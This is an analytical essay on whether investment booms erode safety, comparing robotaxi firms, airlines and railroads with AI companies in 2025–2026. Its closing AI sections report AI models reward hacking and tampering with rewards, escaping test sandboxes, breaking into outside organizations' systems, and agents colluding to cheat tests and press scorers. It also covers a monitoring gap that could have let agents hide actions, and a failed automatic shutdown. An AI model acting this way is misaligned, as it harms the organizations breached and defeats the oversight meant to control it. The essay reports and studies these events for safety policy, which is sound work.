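
Uber set up its self-driving group in 2015, General Motors bought Cruise in 2016, and Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project. All three had wealthy backers during the same investment boom.

On 18 March 2018 an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path.

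When the car did detect the emergency, its software delayed braking for one second because Uber wanted to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking to prevent possible radar interference. The last safeguard was the woman in the driver's seat, whose phone was streaming a television show.

The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. The group had over 1,000 employees but no safety division, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing. In the fall of 2017 Uber cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. It rarely checked the video from the cameras facing its operators, although it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules in under a year.

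A safety manager would have cost very little for a group that size, so lack of money is a poor explanation for not having one. Removing the second operator looks more like haste, because Uber chose more test driving over closer supervision.

### Cruise in San Francisco

In August 2023 California allowed Cruise to charge the public for driverless rides in San Francisco, and the company expanded. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire truck, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles limited how many cars it could run. Koopman reports in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that Cruise kept expanding within that limit and planned to open in other cities.

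On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The software misclassified this as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as Cruise had programmed it to do in such cases, and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Koopman points out that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by making the car wait for a remote worker's approval before it moved again. He thinks Cruise may have chosen the immediate maneuver because people had complained about its cars blocking traffic.

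More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the next day. Staff didn't mention it at the meetings. They tried to play a video that showed it, but internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing it. In an investigation published by Cruise (2024), the law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but didn't find that anyone had intended to mislead them. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California.

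California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs, and the company cut 24% of its staff. In 2024 GM gave up on Cruise's robotaxis, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025).

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can calculate crash rates. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers 56.7 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. It sorts crashes into 11 types and compares Waymo's rates with human rates based on police reports and state mileage figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

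Waymo's *Safety Impact* extends this work to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026:

| | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes with any injury, per million miles | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Crashes with serious injury or death, per million miles | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo adjusted the human injury-crash rate upward to account for unreported crashes. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

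These are the company's own calculations, but outside evidence supports them. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by car insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The second reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 4% higher than human drivers'.

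Nobody can make the same calculation for Cruise, because companies must report crashes but not mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 89 involving Waymo cars. Waymo's cars almost certainly drove much farther, so Cruise probably crashed more often per mile. But that doesn't mean Cruise injured more people than human drivers would have. Cruise said the October crash was its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. By Waymo's estimate, human drivers in San Francisco would have about two serious-injury crashes over that distance.

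### Money, deadlines, management or regulation?

Access to money doesn't explain the difference well, because all three companies had plenty. GM owned about 79% of Cruise but largely left it to run itself.

Regulation doesn't explain the difference between Waymo and Uber or Cruise either. Waymo first opened to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, a state where Uber had tested under light rules, and in San Francisco it had the same regulators as Cruise. Regulators mattered more after the crashes. Arizona suspended Uber's testing within eight days, and California took Cruise's driverless cars off the road in about three weeks.

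Haste is a more plausible explanation. Waymo worked for 11 years before offering driverless rides to the public, and began in a city where human drivers have less than a third as many injury crashes per mile as in San Francisco. Cruise took eight years and started in San Francisco. In its annual report for 2022, GM said Cruise's goal was to deliver its services "as soon as possible", although it also promised that safety would set the pace. But the NTSB's findings on Uber don't mention investors or a deadline, and Quinn Emanuel didn't examine whether Cruise's cars were safe.

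Management is the best explanation of the four, and it overlaps with haste. Managers at Uber removed the second operator, and managers at Cruise kept expanding after the fire truck collision. However, investigators looked closely at how these companies were run because something had gone wrong. They might find failings at Waymo too if they looked as closely, and its better record may be due more to its engineers or its six-year head start on Uber than to its managers.

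Companies can evidently differ a great deal in safety during a boom, and frontier AI companies may too. But comparing companies within one boom can't reveal an effect the boom had on all of them. If the boom led Uber, Cruise and Waymo each to put cars on public roads a year too early, the differences between their safety records wouldn't show it.

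## Does plentiful money or scarce money do more harm to safety?

In established industries, there is stronger evidence that scarce money harms safety than that plentiful money does. American airlines tended to have somewhat more accidents after less profitable years, and American railroads let their track decay in the 1960s as their finances collapsed. But injuries also tend to rise in busy years, when companies hire inexperienced workers. None of these findings comes from a speculative boom in a new technology.

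### Airline profits and accidents

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, with its accidents in the following year. The delay matters because crashes are expensive, so low profits in the same year as an accident might be a result of it.

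In Rose's model, an airline's expected number of accidents is its number of flights times its risk per flight. That risk depends on the airline's operating margin and on flying conditions, such as the average length of a flight. The model also adjusts for each calendar year to remove the effects of changes that affected every airline alike, such as better air traffic control.

An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval includes both a 14% reduction and no effect.

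Good managers might account for both the profits and the safety, so Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. The link between profits and safety became stronger and clearer. Consistently good management can't explain that result, although a change of managers still could.

She also looked at incidents, meaning hazards that stopped short of an accident. These are far more common than accidents, so they allow a sharper test. The effects below are worked out from her estimates, with each airline compared with itself:

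| Effect of a 5-point rise in operating margin | Accidents, 1957–86 | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small airlines | −13% | −19% |
| Medium airlines | −9% | −13% |
| Large airlines | −3% (could be zero) | +4% |

Rose suggests that the largest airlines may raise money more easily, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the safety regulator, may watch them more closely. Even her "small" airlines were fairly big, because she had to leave out commuter airlines.

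The incident figures depend on what airlines choose to report. Foreign flights appear to have had at most 5% as many incidents as comparable domestic flights, yet they had more accidents, so airlines probably left many incidents abroad unreported. If airlines in financial trouble also reported less, the true effect at small airlines would be larger than the table shows, and the odd result for large airlines might disappear.

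Rose also found that small airlines with more working capital (roughly, short-term assets minus short-term debts) reported more incidents, a result she found hard to interpret. Her study is therefore better evidence that profits affect safety than that spare cash does. This distinction matters in a boom, because investors may give plenty of cash to a company that has never made a profit.

### Studies that disagree

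Most earlier studies had found no link between profits and accidents. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991) describes one by Golbe of 11 airlines between 1963 and 1970. The more profitable airlines had slightly more accidents, but chance could easily explain the difference. These earlier studies covered few accidents and concentrated on the largest airlines, where Rose's own data also show little effect. Evans studied nearly 100 airlines and got almost the same result as Rose.

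Madsen's later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 is harder to reconcile with Rose's. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, he found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% that an airline's results differed from its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. Perhaps managers who are slightly short of a target can reach it by trimming maintenance or training, while managers who are far short can't. Rose couldn't have detected this pattern because her model gives each extra point of margin the same proportional effect. But Madsen's result doesn't explain why her airlines had more accidents after bad years.

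Savage (1999) raises another objection in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*. About three-quarters of Rose's data come from before 1978, and airlines were switching to safer jets in the 1960s and 1970s. Richer airlines could buy those jets sooner, which might explain her result. In that case, money would still have improved safety, but through new aircraft, and poorer airlines might not have neglected their old ones.

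Savage also points out that several airlines were in serious financial trouble in the early 1980s, yet those were some of the safest years on record. One explanation he offers is that cuts take time to affect safety, since an airline that cuts its training program still employs the pilots it has already trained.

### New airlines after 1978

Congress began removing controls on airline routes and fares in 1978. Many people feared that competition would squeeze safety budgets, as supporters of the 1938 Act had argued.

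Rose reports that established airlines had 54% fewer accidents per flight in 1979–85 than in 1970–78. Accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71%, which makes widespread neglect of maintenance unlikely. By Savage's figures, the decline in accidents per flight slowed from about 8% a year in the 1970s to 2% a year in the 1980s, and the rate rose slightly in the early 1990s. He attributes the slowdown to a lack of new technology, since airlines were still flying many of the same types of jet.

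Airline deregulation resembles a boom mainly because it let in new companies. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of death per flight was one in 870,000 on 19 new jet airlines, compared with one in 11.8 million on established airlines. But all the passenger deaths on the new airlines came from three crashes, each on a different airline. Studies that counted all accidents generally found the new airlines no worse, and Evans found that they had about half as many accidents as established airlines for the same amount of flying.

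Later entrants had worse safety records. From 1991 to 1995, new jet airlines had 50% more accidents and incidents per flight than established ones. One of them, ValuJet, suspended operations in 1996 after a crash near Miami exposed problems with its maintenance. Savage estimates that new airlines added only about 1.3 deaths a year, because they flew few of the country's flights.

FAA inspectors couldn't keep up with the new airlines. The number of large jet airlines grew from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while the number of inspectors per airline fell from four to 1.5. The agency admitted that it had left most routine inspections undone because it was certifying new airlines. Accidents didn't visibly increase, but Savage doubts that anyone will ever know how close they came to increasing.

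In a 1986 survey by a pilots' union, 10% of pilots said they were frequently pressed to fly with more equipment out of order than the rules allowed, and another 40% said they sometimes were. The union was hardly neutral, but its members at loss-making airlines were more likely than other members to say that maintenance had declined.

Savage estimates that deregulation caused 9 to 12 extra deaths in the air each year in total, most of them because small commuter planes replaced jets on some routes. He also estimates that it prevented 200 to 300 road deaths each year, because cheaper and more frequent flights drew people out of their cars. (An earlier estimate of 1,700 road deaths avoided seemed implausible to Rose, because it would mean that former drivers accounted for most of the growth in air travel.) An investment boom could save lives in the same way if it made a safer technology cheap,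 even if some companies became more careless.

### Railroads that ran out of money

American railroads had a much longer shortage of money than most airlines. These death rates are from *The Economics of Railroad Safety* (Savage, 1998):

| Year | Workers killed per billion hours worked |
| --- | --- |
| 1920 | 395 |
| 1940 | 210 |
| 1950 | 132 |
| 1960 | 112 |
| 1970 | 130 |
| 1980 | 96 |
| 1990 | 72 |
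| 1996 | 65 |

At its peak in the early 1970s, the death rate was about 30% higher than in 1960. Savage mainly blames the railroads' finances. Several large companies in the East and Midwest were bankrupt or close to it, and they saved money by postponing work on their track. Postponing this work is tempting because it saves money immediately, while the track takes years to deteriorate and customers can't easily see the damage.

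Accidents due to track defects doubled between 1966 and 1974 for the same amount of freight. That probably exaggerates the change, because a derailment that hurt nobody counted only if the damage exceeded a dollar threshold, and the threshold stayed the same while prices rose. But deaths also increased, which inflation can't explain. Railroads were also introducing larger freight cars, which led to more broken rails.

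Savage describes another study by Golbe, of 90 railroads from 1963 to 1967. Railroads that lost money had two-thirds more collisions and derailments for the same amount of freight than profitable ones. Among the unprofitable railroads, those with bigger losses tended to have more accidents. Part of the gap may be due to the kind of work each railroad did. Most collisions and derailments happen while crews sort cars in yards, and a railroad that does a lot of sorting for short trips may be both less profitable and more prone to accidents.

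The effect looks much larger than the one Rose found at airlines, perhaps partly because of regulation. No federal track standards existed when the railroads Golbe studied were postponing repairs, whereas a struggling airline still had to meet the FAA's minimum requirements.

### Profits or inspectors?

The recovery followed two changes in the law. In 1970 Congress gave the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) authority to regulate all areas of railroad safety. Ten years later the Staggers Act let railroads set most of their own prices and made it easier to shed unprofitable lines. The railroads' average return on equity rose from under 2% in the 1970s to 12% in the mid-1990s. Over roughly the same period, collisions and derailments per train mile fell by three-quarters.

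In *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety*, Ellig and McLaughlin attribute about 89% of the fall in the accident rate at major freight railroads after 1978 to the Staggers Act. They measured safety regulation by counting words such as "must" and "prohibited" in the federal rules, and compared the count with accidents at those railroads from 1975 to 2013. They think safety rules helped mostly before the Act passed.

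That percentage seems too precise. A word count can't show whether anyone enforced the rules, and the FRA hired many of its inspectors years after writing its track standards. The Staggers Act also applied to every railroad at once, so its effects are hard to separate from those of other changes around 1980.

The timing gives some support to the view that inspections helped reduce accidents. Accidents caused by bad track rose by two-thirds between 1975 and 1978, then began to fall. Inspections increased sharply in 1978, but railroads didn't greatly increase their capital spending on track until 1982.

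From 1982, however, track spending and inspections rose together, so statistical analysis can't show how much each contributed. Savage thinks the spending directly caused the improvement of the 1980s, but railroads and regulators disagree about why the railroads spent more. The railroads say that companies naturally invest once they are making money, while regulators say that the companies finally had enough money to do what inspectors had been asking.

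Neither side can easily explain why the rate of accidents caused by faulty locomotives and cars fell by about two-thirds after 1981, even though railroads' capital spending on equipment declined in the 1980s and there were barely more inspections at the end of the period than at the start. Railroads were doing less sorting in yards by then, which explains part of the fall. Freight customers and leasing companies were also buying more of the cars, so some of the new equipment does not appear in the railroads' accounts.

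Savage (2004), in *Trends in Transportation Employee Injuries Since Economic Deregulation*, compared injuries that kept workers from their normal duties in three deregulated industries (railroads, trucking and aviation) with similar injuries in manufacturing. Before deregulation, the railroads' injury rate was rising by about 10% a year relative to manufacturing, and afterward it fell. Deregulation made no detectable difference in trucking or aviation, so removing economic controls evidently doesn't improve safety by itself. Deregulation rescued the railroads' finances, unlike those of the other two industries, but the railroads also had new inspectors.

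The historian Mark Aldrich credits both changes, according to Hagley's *Back on Track American Railroad Accidents and Safety 1965-2015*. That seems the fairest reading, because an inspector could find a rotten tie on a bankrupt railroad but couldn't pay to replace it, and profits alone had not persuaded nineteenth-century railroads to buy safer couplers.

### Injuries in busy years

Workers' injuries tend to rise when the economy grows and fall when it shrinks, the opposite of the pattern in Rose's airline accidents. Savage found that injury rates in all four industries he studied rose in the late 1970s, fell in the recession of the early 1980s, rose again late in the decade and fell in the early 1990s. The usual explanation is that growing companies hire less skilled people, who have more accidents and are the first to lose their jobs in a slump.

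Some of this pattern may come from reporting, since Boone and van Ours found that workers report fewer injuries when jobs are scarce. Suppose five in every hundred workers are hurt every year. If they report 90% of their injuries in an expansion and 80% in a recession, the official rate falls from 4.5 to 4.0 per hundred, and work appears 11% safer. Deaths would be a good check, and Savage's figures leave them out. But deaths on American railroads also fell steeply in the slump of 1908, and companies could hardly have hidden that many, so busy years probably did make railroad work more dangerous.

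Injury rates unexpectedly fell during the long economic expansion of the late 1990s, and government statisticians couldn't tell Savage why. Apparently, injury rates don't have to rise when the economy grows fast.

Pressure from investors can harm safety even at a company with plenty of money. In the mid-1990s the Union Pacific railroad bought two others and grew by 80%. To recover some of the cost and show shareholders that the purchases had paid off, it cut jobs, including those of dispatchers and supervisors. Savage reports that delays and accidents soon rose noticeably, and customers and the government demanded a remedy. He also suggests that a railroad might skimp on safety to make its accounts look better before selling shares. Companies sell many shares in a boom, so this temptation may be strongest when money is easiest to raise.

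### Fast harm and slow harm

The findings on profits and on busy years are compatible, because a company can be short of cash, short of time or both. A railroad with few trains and no money neglects its track, while one with full trains and healthy profits may put beginners to work on crowded lines. Safety is probably worst when a company has more work than its staff can handle and no money to hire more people, as may have happened on British railways after they cut staff in 1849.

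The danger from crowding and inexperience falls as soon as business slows, while neglected maintenance can take years to cause accidents. A bust could therefore make an industry safer at first and more dangerous later, and a study that ended after two years would show only the improvement.

These studies provide less evidence about speculative booms than their subject suggests. Rose adjusts for each calendar year, which removes anything that affected every airline at once, including any industry-wide effect of a boom. Her low-profit airlines were also mostly established companies in trouble. A start-up with large losses but enough investors' cash to last five years would look equally distressed by her measure, though it could afford all the maintenance it wanted. By the 1960s, airlines and railroads also knew a good deal about how their equipment failed, which the builders of a new technology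 often don't.

A better study would compare similar companies in the same new industry, some of which happened to need money just before the market turned and some just after. Researchers would have to follow them for at least a decade and include the companies that closed, whose equipment might still be running under a new owner.

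## Is the AI investment boom eroding safety practices?

Leading AI companies have loosened some of their safety promises since 2025, and in early 2026 Anthropic was building training tasks faster than it could check them. But during the same boom, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training and put more engineers or computing power into security. How much investment contributed to these changes is hard to tell, because competition and the models' abilities grew at the same time.

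### Trillions of dollars

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned a combined capital spend of up to $740 billion for 2026, according to figures in Fortune's October article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. They spent about $410 billion in 2025. By late October, the four companies and Oracle had also committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, by Bloomberg's count, which includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Goldman Sachs estimates that expanding AI will cost more than $7 trillion over the next five years, according to Mills (2026), *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*.

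More and more of this money is borrowed. Reuters reported in November, citing the Bank of England, that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Alphabet and Meta, which used to pay for such projects easily out of profits, were spending more cash than their businesses brought in.

OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on investors. Anthropic filed confidentially for a share listing in early June at a valuation of $965 billion (Dina, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*, 2026). OpenAI followed on 8 June (The Straits Times, *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic*, 2026). By September both were preparing to list at valuations of several trillion dollars. Anthropic's annualized sales were about $65 billion at the end of July, so even the June valuation was about 15 times that. Investors who pay that much are counting on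 profits from models that don't exist yet. AI shares fell sharply that autumn, but it is too early to say whether the bust has begun.

### From shareholders to testers

Investment can create pressure to shorten safety tests even if no investor asks for it. A company valued on its future models has to keep producing them, and Mills describes OpenAI and Anthropic as under pressure to improve their models steadily to justify their valuations. Both companies also have to keep customers from switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run.

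OpenAI made an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the three months to June, according to Yicai's Chinese business report *OpenAI Suspends Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks* (Liu, 2026). That is a loss of about $950 million a week. Holding a new model back for tests doesn't cause these losses, but each week of waiting postpones the sales that are supposed to end them. Liu adds that some shareholders were disappointed with OpenAI's growth because Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter was over $11.5 billion.

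Shareholders can also make a company more careful. A company selling shares to the public has to disclose serious risks, and a scandal just before the sale could lower the share price. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, suggests that American technology companies may be learning that they can't please investors with products too dangerous to release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes two AI companies as competing to look the most careful about safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers leave.

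Employees have some influence too. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it hadn't slowed down in August 2026 (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). He expected market pressure to help determine how long any slowdown lasted.

### Promises that now depend on rivals

A safety framework is an AI company's published rules on the tests and safeguards that different model capabilities require. Anthropic published an early one in September 2023, promising to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could end up less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued.

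Critics were not persuaded. In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organizers cited the February decision and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

OpenAI had already made its rules more flexible. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are serious, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

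Both changes make one company's caution depend on how its competitors behave, much as in the race models. Both companies cited competition from rivals as the reason and said little about money. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise its framework again to cover training as well as release. That would make the framework stricter in at least one way, because a model can do damage before release, during training or testing.

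A company's actions can also differ from its promises. Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026, months after dropping its promise to do so. But the pause lasted only weeks, and a binding promise would matter most if safety required a year-long pause when a rival was about to take the lead.

### How long do testers get?

The clearest public evidence of shorter testing comes from the Financial Times, which reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with its new model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and outsiders can't extend the comparison because companies don't regularly publish how long testers have had each model.

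The number of days is a crude measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, considered its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 that summer a big improvement on earlier ones. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning helped rule out deliberate underperformance and caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a new checklist meant to show that the results weren't misleading.

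But the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in evaluations. A month of testing may therefore give less assurance than it did two years earlier.

The best evidence that AI work proceeded faster than it could be checked is Anthropic's own account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks in small simulated settings called environments, each with its own scoring, and receives rewards for success. If the scoring is flawed, the model can learn to collect rewards by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and cases that needed a human decision were piling up.

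In April it froze all changes to these environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and put those back only after repairing them. It still missed some problems, partly because reviewers had dismissed real ones as false alarms.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that had allowed cheating, to see how much bad environments matter. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' simulated systems and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of such behavior, but the experiment shows how a backlog in checking environments could make a model more dangerous.

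Britain's railway inspectors in the 1840s and America's airline inspectors in the 1980s fell behind in much the same way. The AI investment boom may have caused Anthropic's backlog too, but Anthropic doesn't explain why it was building environments so quickly. A company funded by its own profits might have built them as quickly to keep up with OpenAI.

### Engineers and computing power

Starting in April 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before its members could go back, and most had done so by early summer.

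OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a company system that monitors models during training and testing and alerts staff to attempts at unauthorized access or data theft. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. With a fixed amount of computing power, OpenAI can therefore do about 17% less of that work.

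The boom probably helps companies pay for monitoring that they might decide they couldn't afford if they were short of cash. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter and could pay for the monitoring only because investors covered the losses.

Neither company publishes regular figures for the share of its staff or computing power that goes to safety. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team studying how to control AI smarter than people. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount. Without totals, outsiders can't tell whether safety work is keeping up. A company that doubles the computing power it gives to safety while tripling its total can truthfully announce a large increase, even though safety's share has fallen by a third.

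### What companies publish

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, who note that most of the measures remain voluntary. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers provided safety reports for only 3.6% of them, or about 31. Many of the others were presumably too weak to need one. A yearly figure for the most capable models would be more useful.

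Some Chinese companies have recently begun to publish more about safety. Tencent released an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests of the most serious risks, and DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro could escape human control.

Counts of AI incidents are hard to interpret because nobody has a good measure of exposure from which to calculate an incident rate. *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. That is a rise of 55%, but people were also using AI far more.

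The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit critical of the AI companies, asks a panel of experts to grade them in its AI Safety Index. Between the December 2024 and December 2025 editions, Anthropic rose from C to C+, OpenAI from D+ to C+, Google DeepMind from D+ to C, and Meta from F to D. The grades are poor but improved during a year of enormous investment. Some of the improvement may not be real, because the institute changed its criteria between editions. All the grades also predate the incidents of 2026.

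### Test models in real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also got into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an investigation by the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. It describes about 1,200 agents (copies of a model working on tasks) that were supposed to be separate but were in contact with each other. The agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

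Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered outside organizations' systems, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth in September. Someone had mistakenly left the test environments connected to the internet, so these models hadn't broken out of them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Most were by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved an OpenAI model. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

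The companies describe weak safeguards in their own accounts. Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defense, the setup of the test environment, when it needed several. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on what it considered the riskiest work and hadn't covered every training run in which models used tools. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

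In a pilot review earlier in 2026, outside reviewers METR and Redwood also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its main safeguards, but that the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

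The reviewers' independence was also limited. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* on the forum LessWrong objected to OpenAI's restrictive terms of access. The reader wanted companies to give investigators the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash, and to be legally required to do so if necessary.

These incidents are hard to use as evidence that safety is eroding, because most of them happened during safety tests. Testers had switched off some of the models' safeguards to find out how dangerous the models could be. A company would have had fewer incidents if it ran no such tests, and would have reported fewer if it didn't search its records. Anthropic's first three cases amount to about one per 47,000 runs. At that rate, a company doing 100,000 similar runs a year would expect about two incidents a year.

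Still, checking that a test environment is cut off from the internet costs very little compared with what these companies spend, so lack of money is a poor explanation, as it was for Uber's missing safety manager. Haste is a better explanation, although some of the people involved may not have expected a model to do this.

### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was still on hold when the company announced the pause on 18 August 2026. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next new model would still arrive soon and that the delay would affect later ones. Several news reports that month described the two separate measures as a pause in a large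 training run.

OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's framework. Liu quotes skeptics who pointed out that outsiders couldn't check any of this. A company might also blame safety for a training run that had gone badly for other reasons. OpenAI's explanation is still believable, because the company had just suffered a break-in that outside investigators confirmed.

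Anthropic at first took a different position, arguing in a report on 14 August that a pause on its most capable models wasn't necessary if it followed the safeguards described there. Seventeen days later, it disclosed that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The two statements are compatible because most of its other training had continued.

The new safeguards were soon tested when, on 20 September, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

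OpenAI then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, a much broader pause than the one in August. It had teams of agents try to break out of the restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the escape.

These pauses were real but short. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan they were a good first step, but that instead of "ad hoc decisions" the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify. He also thought serious preventive controls were still missing.

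### Coxon, Robinson and others who left

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reports that he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but considered current models low-risk. Anthropic had said in August that it wanted the industry to agree on a verifiable way of slowing down as soon as possible.

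David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports. By August, several other people with safety roles had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, though they may have left for reasons unrelated to safety.

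Robinson's criticism deserves particular weight because he saw the evidence behind OpenAI's public reports. But unhappy employees are more likely than satisfied ones to leave and speak out, so we can't judge from resignations what most of the staff think. We also can't tell from them whether investors were to blame. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety in 2024, before most of the recent spending. He told Mills that people inside the companies continually argue about whether they should stop.

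### Precautions that cost something

Calls for caution are easier to believe when a company gives something up. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking ability. Instead, it gave the model to selected organizations to find and fix weaknesses in their software. It did this two months before filing for a stock market listing, when an impressive public release would have been welcome. In June it put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, so the restriction only delayed sales.

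Moonshot, a Chinese company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. This lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's October 2026 article *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reduced the improvement by about a sixth, and Moonshot still released a model far more capable of hacking than its last one.

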